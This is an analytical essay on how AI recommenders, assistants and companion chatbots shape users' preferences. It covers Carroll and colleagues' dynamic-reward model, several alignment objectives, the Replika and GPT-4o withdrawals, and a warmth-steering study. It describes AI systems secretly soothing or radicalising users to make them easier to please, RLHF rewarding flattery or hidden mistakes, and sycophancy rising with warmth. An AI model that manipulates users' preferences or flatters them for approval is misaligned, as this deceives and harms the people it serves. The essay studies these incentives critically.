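The Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. All online platforms except those run by the smallest companies must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use. A platform that offers several versions must let users switch between them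 easily.

This gives users a choice about how a feed will influence them, which is some protection for wants that have yet to form. But the law requires only an option, so the profiled feed can remain the default. The algorithmic feed was the default on X, and 76% of participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were using it. A feed without profiling can also rank posts by overall popularity, and so give everyone a taste for the same things. If it shows posts from the accounts a user follows, it will include accounts the user found through the algorithm, so someone who switches after five years may get a feed that the old recommender largely chose.

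The same law forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This ban also protects decisions, such as whether to accept a subscription or close an account. The law comes closest to protecting the formation of wants where it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Its preamble mentions interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addiction. A regulator could use these duties to question a feed that makes millions of people crave it, even if every click was a free and informed choice. The duties don't cover a feed that merely gives a user different tastes from the ones they would otherwise have had, and they don't give that user a right to know what the feed never showed them.

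## An AI assistant whose user's preferences change

People can tell an AI assistant what they want, whereas a recommender has to guess it from their clicks. But they may later tell the assistant the opposite. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

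If the assistant refuses Alice's request for fast food, it overrides what she wants now. It could have avoided the conflict by preventing that wish from forming, perhaps by planning such good dinners that she never thought of fast food. Or it could have erased her earlier wish to eat well by soothing her worries about her health. In one version, the assistant has learned during training that soothing Alice leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but content, which would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

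Alice asked for refusals, much as people ask an app to limit their screen time, and her request makes those refusals easier to defend. But she never asked the assistant to manage her appetite. If it secretly kept her from wanting fast food, it would serve her goal by a means she hadn't agreed to.

The reason for her later request also matters, though she may use the same words whatever the reason. She may have a craving after a bad day, which is the situation the instruction was for, or she may have thought it over and changed her mind, deciding that she would rather enjoy her food.

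### A model of changing preferences

Most methods of training AI systems to do what people want assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes whatever affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. The AI then takes an action $a_t$, which can change both the world and the person. The probability of each result is

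$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

The reward $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ measures how good that step is to someone in cognitive state $\theta$, which need not be the person's state when the step happens. For example, we can use Alice's state when she gave the instruction to evaluate the meal she will order next month, or her state when she orders the meal to evaluate the earlier instruction.

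A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal by the standard of $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected total of $R_\theta$ over all the steps. If one policy is optimal by the standard of every cognitive state the person could reach, the AI should presumably follow it. Otherwise, the situation is normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which standard counts.

To define influence, the model needs a no-influence baseline. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of never doing anything. A policy $\pi$ influences the person over $H$ steps if

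$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This definition covers preventing a preference as well as creating one, because both make the person's cognitive states differ from what they would have been. But it is very broad because $\theta$ includes beliefs, so an assistant that tells Alice how much salt is in a burger may influence her as much as one that lies to her.

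As with the betting assistant, someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline can be hard to define in practice. In an example about clickbait, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. Under his original preferences, each push towards conspiracy theories scores −100, even if it comes after he has been converted, and each step without one scores +10. Once converted, he scores each push at +100 and each step without one at −100.

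The table compares two policies over three steps.

| Standard used for scoring | Leave Bob alone | Push at every step |
|---|---|---|
| His original preferences | 30 | −300 |
| His preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| Whatever he prefers at each step | 30 | 100 |

The first two rows make the case normatively ambiguous. The third row is roughly how a recommender trained for long-run engagement is scored, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. The first push loses 100 points and each later push gains 100. Over two steps, pushing totals 0 points and leaving Bob alone totals 20. Over any longer period pushing scores higher, and its lead grows by 90 points with each extra step.

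Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting in which the AI can move a person from one cognitive state to another but never back. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction over a long enough period will always make the change. If the change greatly reduces reward at first, the period must be longer.

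One reason to discount the converted Bob's opinion is that the AI produced it, but the scores don't record where an opinion came from. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. When she has more energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people who side with the original Bob would side with the energetic Diana, so no formula that uses only the scores can agree with them in both cases.

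One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers could hardly get people to express everything relevant as scores. This seems right, but it means the difficulty lies partly in using scores.

### Lock-in

An obvious remedy is to serve only the preferences Bob had at the start. The AI then gains nothing from making him easier to please, since his later scores don't count. This works well if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him such theories and, if he loses interest, push him back toward them.

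This is lock-in, which means holding a person to their earlier preferences so that later ones either cannot form or are disregarded. Asking Bob again every few months what he wants may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask for more of the same.

The clearest example of prevention in the paper comes from a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The player cares about the team's score but also enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them like it more. Let $\theta$ run from 0, for someone who enjoys only delivering plates, to 1, for someone who enjoys only delivering onions. Each onion the player delivers moves $\theta$ halfway to 1:

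$$\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta_t).$$

Suppose a player who starts with $\theta = 0$ wanders across the kitchen and could easily bring back an onion, which would help the team. Delivering it would raise $\theta$ to ½, and the player would then want to spend more time on onions, which has no value under their initial preferences. A robot that serves those initial preferences therefore has a reason to block the delivery.

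A robot that serves whatever the player prefers at each moment has a reason to create a taste for onions rather than prevent it. Players who like onions are easier to please, because each soup gives them three enjoyable deliveries instead of one. So the robot blocks the plates until the player gives in and learns to like onions. In both cases, nobody has asked whether the player would be better off liking onions.

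Serving people's initial preferences can also lead them to abandon those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will talk him into poetry and satisfy that ambition by keeping him writing, even though he now wants to stop.

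Some people would defend the assistant, since a great ambition can matter more than enjoyment. That is a good reason to encourage Derek to try poetry, but a much weaker reason to keep pushing him after he has tried it and no longer wants it.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue when preferences change. Most of them add up $R_\theta$ over all the steps and differ mainly in which $\theta$ they use. The two middle columns below are inferences from the formulas, since the paper doesn't distinguish between preventing a preference and overriding it.

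| Objective | Does it reward preventing a preference? | Does it reward overriding one? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: score each step by the person's preferences at that step | Yes, if the person would be harder to please with it | Yes, if later satisfaction outweighs the cost | Converts Bob |
| Final: score every step by the preferences the person ends up with | Yes, if the person will then score the whole period higher | Yes, if the person approves in the end | Gives the AI free rein to produce approval |
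| Initial: score every step by the preferences the person started with | Yes, if it would get in the way of the original ones | Yes, if it conflicts with the original ones | Lock-in, and Derek's unhappy life as a poet |
| Natural shifts: score each step by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | Not directly, but prevention can be a side effect | Yes, especially if the AI's own influence produced the preference | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and ignores improvements the AI could bring about |
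| Constrained real-time: maximise real-time reward without changing how preferences would have developed | No, the constraint forbids it | Sometimes, if it satisfies the person more at other steps | Often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic: score only the next step, by current preferences | Not for later gain, but prevention can be a side effect | Not for later gain, though it ignores earlier and later preferences | Serves clickbait |
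| Privileged: score every step by one chosen set of preferences | Yes, if it would get in the way of the chosen ones | Yes, if it conflicts with the chosen ones | Somebody has to choose, and the AI can still push the person away from the chosen set |
| ParetoUD: accept only policies that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and then rule out any that could be better for one version at no cost to the others | Only if every version accepts the policy | Only if every version accepts the policy | May permit only inaction |

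The real-time objective can go wrong even when there is no ambiguity. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and a push at 0. A push changes their cognitive state, and they then score being left alone at 25 and a push at 20. In both states they would rather be left alone. But over three steps, pushing them twice and then leaving them alone earns $0+20+25=45$, while leaving them alone throughout earns 15. The AI gains only because the person uses higher numbers after a push. Pettigrew's weighted sum of selves has the same problem of matching scales.

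The final objective repeats the mistake of justifying a nudge by later approval. It would convert Bob even if the AI had only one step, because he would score the push at 100 in hindsight. It keeps Derek a poet until the last step and then lets him stop, apparently so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of what he has been through.

Developers may already be using something like this objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, raters compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers the raters prefer. Since raters judge an answer after reading it, flattery or a well-hidden mistake can win their approval. But this training resembles the objective only if each fragment of text counts as a separate step, and it looks myopic if each complete answer counts as one step.

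A myopic AI, like a myopic recommender, has no reason to give up reward now to make its user more pliable later. But a myopic system can also fail to account for the harm its influence does later. Clickbait attracts clicks at first but eventually makes people distrust the feed, which is partly why YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender that picks each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole session optimizes only one choice at a time, but if the company keeps retraining it on the results, it can end up with the strategy that long-run training would have found.

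### Why the safest objective may permit only inaction

ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ by the standard of $\theta$. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta.$$

This objective is the most favourable to preferences that never form. It gives a veto to every cognitive state the person could reach, including those they will never be in if the AI goes ahead. When people approved of the nudge that kept them child-free, the preferences they would have had as devoted parents didn't count, but under this objective those preferences could block the nudge.

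Inaction always passes this test, because the test compares each policy with inaction, and it is often the only policy that passes. By Bob's original standard, each push is 110 points worse than leaving him alone, so every policy that includes a push fails. Diana's preferences when she is tired can rule out every nudge in the same way. The more ways a person's preferences could change, the more standards a policy has to meet. An assistant that could lead Alice to care about her health, or to stop caring about it, may find little it can do about her meals that she would welcome whichever preferences she ended up with.

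The test does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer the AI to encourage cooking, and Taylor the teacher would prefer it to encourage teaching, but all three versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The test doesn't determine which one, and if Taylor becomes a cook, the teacher's preferences will never form.

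ParetoUD also compares actions with doing nothing, which may be the wrong baseline. If Alice's eating habits are slowly making her ill, inaction is a poor standard, and a possible Alice who doesn't mind being ill could block help that the other possible Alices want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for a feed that could radicalise people. For a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people, the test is more useful as a prompt to ask who would object and why.

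### Taking away the reason to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are best. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's preferences are one example. They aim to train an AI that has no incentive to control delicate things, even if its actions still affect them.

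An action can earn reward along several causal paths. If an assistant reassures Alice about her health, she may enjoy the conversation, which is one path. She may also worry less and so be easier to please tomorrow, which is another path, and this one runs through her preferences. A path-specific objective leaves out the second path. Write $\mathcal{U}(a,Z)$ for the total reward when the AI takes action $a$ and the delicate part of the world is $Z$. Ordinary training maximises $\mathcal{U}(a,Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is what the delicate part becomes after that action. The new objective is

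$$\mathcal{U}(a,Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is what it would have become after some default action $\bar a$.

Suppose that reassuring Alice takes up her time, which subtracts 1 point today, but raises her enjoyment of tomorrow's burger from 2 points to 8. Under ordinary training, reassuring her scores 7 points and not reassuring her scores 2, so the assistant reassures her. The path-specific objective scores the burger as an unreassured Alice would, so reassurance scores only 1 point and the assistant doesn't offer it. But if she enjoys the conversation and it adds 1 point today, reassurance scores 3 points against 2 even under the path-specific objective. Her worries then still fade, although the assistant no longer has an incentive to change her.

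Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge such side effects. Their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. But Carroll and colleagues argue that many real settings don't appear stable, citing a simulated recommender from the same paper.

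The method also requires a good causal model of how users change, because experiments alone cannot generally reveal path-specific effects over more than one step. With such a model, the method would remove the incentive to prevent preferences as well as the incentive to create them. That would answer part of the complaint about manipulation, but it would do little for someone who never develops an interest because of a side effect of the assistant's behavior, since they still end up without the interest.

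### Legitimate value change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target of alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those values and reasons. When someone changes their mind because they have learned something, an assistant can serve the preferences they would have with better information. If Alice wants fast food only because she wrongly believes it has become healthier, the assistant can correct her. But if she now cares more about pleasure and less about a long life, her new preference is no better informed than her old one, and more facts won't settle which one the assistant should serve.

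They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would not assume it knows what a person wants, and it would help them make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It would recognise that their values can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. Faced with Alice's order, such an assistant might remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether she has changed her mind, which would be much better than silently applying either preference.

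The proposal still depends on telling manipulation from help, which the AI researcher Nora Ammann has called the problem of legitimate value change. Blocking every change would lock people into their current preferences, and accepting every change would excuse whatever the AI did to them, so it is more promising to look at how a change came about. Someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better knows what they are doing and can stop. Alice doesn't know that her assistant is soothing her worries to make her easier to please, so she has no chance to object.

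Such a test is harder to apply to prevention, because there is no change to examine. Alice may keep wanting healthy food for ten years because she thinks it over every January, or because her assistant has hidden every reason to reconsider. An account of legitimate value change therefore also has to cover when it is legitimate for someone's values to stay the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on people's judgements about ideal assistance, using standards that society has agreed on. This would improve on asking raters which answer they like. But raters who read a conversation can judge an open refusal more easily than they can notice what the assistant left out, so this training may also be worse at detecting when an assistant prevents a preference from forming than when it overrides one.

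### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences, so developers should set limits on how they do it. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They propose five principles for how an AI system may change people:

- It should not set a person's urges, goals, commitments and values persistently against one another.
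- The person should endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
- The AI should not move their preferences too far from a baseline.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The third principle has a formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at step $t$ between the preferences the AI is expected to produce and those expected under the baseline. An acceptable policy satisfies

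$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\leq B\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta_t\leq\delta_{\max}\text{ for every }t.$$

Suppose Alice's desire for fast food would stay at 6 out of 10 without the assistant, but would fall to 5, 4 and then 3 over three months with it. The distances of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. If the budget $B$ were 5, this would be too much influence, and so would raising her desire to 7, 8 and 9. A budget therefore limits preventing a want and creating one equally, which is an advantage over tests that detect only unwelcome new preferences.

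However, the formula compares averages, so a policy equally likely to raise Alice's desire to 9 or lower it to 3 would still have an expected result of 6 and use none of her influence budget. The result also depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, and that respecting the person's agency may then require intervening.

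On its own, the second principle would have the same weakness as the final objective, because the assistant could produce the endorsement. The other principles are meant to limit this, and the fourth is the most useful for Alice. Under it, the assistant could correct an exaggerated fear about her health but could not soothe a justified one by making her underestimate the danger. The principle covers only factual errors, so it doesn't restrict an assistant that changes what Alice cares about without misleading her. It could also allow the assistant to prevent a preference from forming by hiding new information from her, since this need not make her existing beliefs less accurate.

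The framework is still preliminary. Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure preferences or how large the budget should be, and they present the five principles as one possible set. A developer could adopt the idea of a budget now but would have to make most of the difficult choices itself.

### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, says they should consider the intent behind instructions as well as the wording. This is hard to apply to Alice because she has given two clear instructions that conflict. Her latest instruction would usually be the better guide to her intent, but she gave the first one so that it would apply when she later asked for something else.

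Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit their psychological weaknesses. Claude should also avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection, a concern that matters most for companion chatbots. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

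The disclosure test would catch an assistant that soothed Alice to make her easier to please. It is less reliable for well-intentioned prevention, because an assistant that kept takeaway advertisements out of Alice's sight might be comfortable telling her so and still never mention it. Requiring the assistant to tell her would protect her better, because she could then decide whether she wanted the filter.

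## Companion chatbots and the attachments people form to them

Alice wanted help with her meals, but some people come to want the chatbot's company. Companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations, and people also use ordinary assistants this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which 33% said they had turned to AI in the previous year for company, social contact or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

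A company that worries about these attachments can prevent a preference by designing its chatbot so that they rarely form, or override one by withdrawing the chatbot once people are attached. Withdrawals by two companies are well documented.

### Replika

Luka's app Replika gives users a chatbot companion. Subscribers could designate it as a partner or spouse and engage in erotic role-play with it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*). The regulator cited reports that minors could reach sexual content, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The Garante gave Luka 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults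 outside Italy.

Luka gave users no official notice of the change, as PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reported. Companions that used to flirt now changed the subject. Travis Butterworth, who had "married" a Replika called Lily Rose in the app, described it as "a shell of her former self" in Lincoln Daily News' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*

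On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the only way to make up for these users' loss was "to give them their partners back exactly the way they were", according to TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*. People who joined later did not get the feature.

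De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users from Reddit groups about the app to rate eight relationships. On average, these users reported more closeness, support and satisfaction with their Replika than with a close human friend, though less than with a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things for ever and rated how much they would mourn each one. On a 100-point scale, the average was 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both samples came from Replika's online communities, so they probably overrepresent devoted users.

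To study the withdrawal, the researchers analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, using software to classify their tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The balance of positive and negative posts had not worsened over the same weeks of 2022. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, and found that 40 linked the sadness to losing a Replika. The posts are good evidence that some users were grieving, but they are not a reliable guide to how many, because people with a complaint are more likely to post.

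Finally, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. For some users the companion stayed the same, while for others it became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. The researchers told half of each group that they could go back to the old version. The table shows how much people expected to mourn, out of 100.

| | No option to go back | Option to go back |
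|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold by only about a quarter. In a similar experiment with 302 users, even an improvement could upset people. Those who imagined that their upgraded companion now also loved over 600 other users scored 40 for mourning, compared with 14 for those whose companion stayed the same.

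### GPT-4o

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After users objected, it brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after announcing the date on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

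OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that people could now adjust the warmth of newer models. That share is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers.

The protest was only partly about companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and finds attachment to the model in 27% of them. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o, or objected that nobody had given them a choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies about 10% of a collection of roughly 57,000 posts as mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI. For attached users, though, the loss resembled the one at Replika. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o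 Shock* (2025) wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning."

### When wanting outlasts liking

These reactions show that losing a chatbot can hurt, but not whether the attachment was worth having. Kirk and colleagues tested how such attachments develop by randomly assigning people to warmer or colder chatbots. They used a "steering vector", a pattern that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, claim to have feelings and express personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and impersonal. Participants talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy.

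The researchers drew on a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, since people can keep craving a drug they no longer enjoy. They measured both on scales from 0 to 100. For liking, they asked people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. For wanting, they asked once a week how sad people were that the week's conversations were over.

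In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen about 3 points and those of the cold ones had risen slightly more. Sadness grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Over the month, the warm versions produced 6 points more sadness than the cold ones. They also made people about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

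The researchers also classified participants by whether their own liking and wanting rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The people whose liking fell while their wanting rose are the most worrying group. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discuss personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of policy with a cold one.

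So wanting and liking diverged modestly, but for nearly half of the participants they rose together. Sadness is also a rough measure of wanting, since someone can be sad to finish a novel without craving another. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, participants could say goodbye to it for no extra pay. The 44% who did had reported more sadness than the others (66 points against 36), which suggests that the answers were sincere. The study is better evidence that people became attached than that they developed a craving.

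If someone still wants something they no longer enjoy, there is less reason to keep satisfying that want. Heathwood proposes that satisfying a want adds to a person's well-being only while its object genuinely appeals to them. But frustrating the want can still hurt, because grief is bad for someone whether or not they still enjoyed what they lost. Parfit's imaginary addict gets no pleasure from the drug, yet suffers greatly if a dose is late.

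Suppose an evening with a companion chatbot gave Nadia 10 points of enjoyment in January but gives her only 3 in June, while an evening at a choir would give her 6. She would gain 3 points each evening by switching to the choir, but if losing the companion caused her 30 points of sadness, she would need ten evenings to make up for it. Ending the attachment slowly might reduce that sadness, and if the attachment had never formed, she could have joined the choir without it. But if Nadia has no choir to join and nobody else to talk to, the chatbot's 3 points may be the best she can get.

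### Preventing attachment by design

Preventing attachment may not make chatbots much less enjoyable for the average user. By the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues' cold chatbots were only slightly less engaging than the warm ones, and people found them about equally helpful throughout. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth. OpenAI now lets users choose a friendlier tone, which gives them more control, but some will choose the level of warmth most likely to make them attached.

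The rule on reliance in Anthropic's constitution limits attachment more directly, though applying it requires judging what a person would endorse on reflection.

Companies also try to keep children away from some products. Replika is officially for adults only, but *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* (datepersonale.md) reports that its developer, Luka, had no age checks before February 2023. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, later fined Luka for breaching data protection law. OpenAI has introduced software that predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18.

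Governments have begun to regulate these designs. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that most of these laws require companies to take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency among minors. For example, a company might stop its chatbot from discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. The same month, California added a requirement for independent audits of how chatbot developers handle risks to children.

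New York has since gone further with a law that will ban twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18 from 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A chatbot will not be allowed to flatter a child or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the law's sponsor objects in a memo to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

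In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a similar rule, the KIDS Act, which would forbid chatbots that minors can use from simulating relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Kirk and colleagues partly answer this question. They found that people who had used the warm chatbots for a month were more interested in AI companionship, but that a single session had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. A company would therefore need to run trials lasting weeks.

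These rules mainly protect minors. For attachment among adults, the state laws rely largely on telling users that they are talking to an AI. This may not achieve much, since the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study became attached despite knowing it.

New York's law will also affect existing attachments. It may keep a fifteen-year-old who has never used a companion chatbot from becoming attached to one. But a classmate whose companion has been professing love for a year may find on 1 January that it has stopped. This change resembles the cold update in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, so the law could cause some of the distress it is meant to prevent.

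### The good that prevention may deny

Attachment to a chatbot can be valuable, especially to someone with few other relationships. De Freitas and colleagues say typical Replika users include people with few offline friends and people going through hard times. They also cite an earlier experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. On the proactive view, preventing such an attachment denies a lonely person the benefit of a new want that a chatbot could satisfy. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a related argument against blanket bans because they can cut children off from beneficial tools.

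Even an antifrustrationist has some reason to agree, because lonely people already want company. A cold chatbot may prevent them from wanting that particular companion, but they will still want company. If nothing else satisfies that desire, it remains frustrated.

Kirk and colleagues' finding of no benefit to health doesn't refute this, since they studied a cross-section of adults and not lonely people in particular. But it does count against assuming that warmth helps. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). Warmth can also make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. In the researchers' tests, their model's rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. If a lonely person wants somebody to understand them,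 a chatbot that agrees with everything may only appear to satisfy that want.

The case for allowing attachment therefore seems strongest for lonely adults who choose it knowingly, and it would be much weaker if the chatbots kept them from meeting people. A month-long study of the general public can't establish how often that happens.

### What a company owes to people it has made attached

Some people think a company that cultivates a desire owes more to people who have it than to people who never developed it. Luka's decision to restore erotic role-play for existing users but not offer it to new ones roughly fits this principle. The UK's tobacco law similarly treats older and younger people differently.

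We can test the principle by keeping the preference the same but changing who caused it. Suppose a rival company closes its companion app, and one of its users asks Luka to recreate the companion they lost. If Post-Acquisition Benefit is right, recreating it could benefit this user as much as getting Lily Rose back would benefit Butterworth. Yet Luka seems to owe this user much less than it owes Butterworth, so its duty to Butterworth can't come from the preference alone.

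It might come from payment or reliance instead. Luka's subscribers had paid for a feature they expected to keep, and a business that built its work around GPT-4o could fairly expect notice of the model's removal, even if nobody there felt any affection for it.

A second test removes those factors by comparing two free apps that never promised to last and that both close after six months' notice. One is a drawing program that some users have grown fond of. The other is a companion trained to say it misses people so that they will use it more. Even if both groups of users are equally sad, the companion's maker seems to owe its users more. For example, it could make the companion less affectionate over several months and admit why the companion used to plead with them to stay. The company caused part of their sadness for its own benefit, so it has a responsibility that the drawing program's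 makers don't have.

The principle therefore still applies, but only to the part of an attachment that the company caused. That part may be small. Average sadness in Kirk and colleagues' study was between 42 and 50 points, and only about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Many people evidently become attached to a chatbot that does little to encourage it. But companies can also cultivate a want through marketing. Replika users say that advertisements promising erotic content drew them to the app, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*.

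Companies owe these users more, but that can't mean satisfying the preference forever. Erotic role-play was a subscription feature, so Luka could earn money by restoring it. A duty to keep providing a feature would reward companies for making customers as attached as possible. Attachment also makes a harmful product harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. It makes more sense to require companies to reduce the harm of ending the attachment through notice, refunds, gradual changes or a temporary option to return to the earlier version.

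A company doesn't owe such remedies to people who never became attached, and it has no general duty to befriend lonely strangers. But it does owe them care before any attachment forms, including not making them dependent just to increase its revenue. Governments, however, have some responsibility for lonely people, including those who have never used a companion, so a legislator can't dismiss the benefits of attachment merely because people who never form one won't miss it.

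Luka's cutoff date was also a poor guide to which users the company had encouraged to want erotic role-play. Someone who joined in January got the option back even if they had never tried it, but someone who signed up on 2 February in response to an advertisement for it did not.

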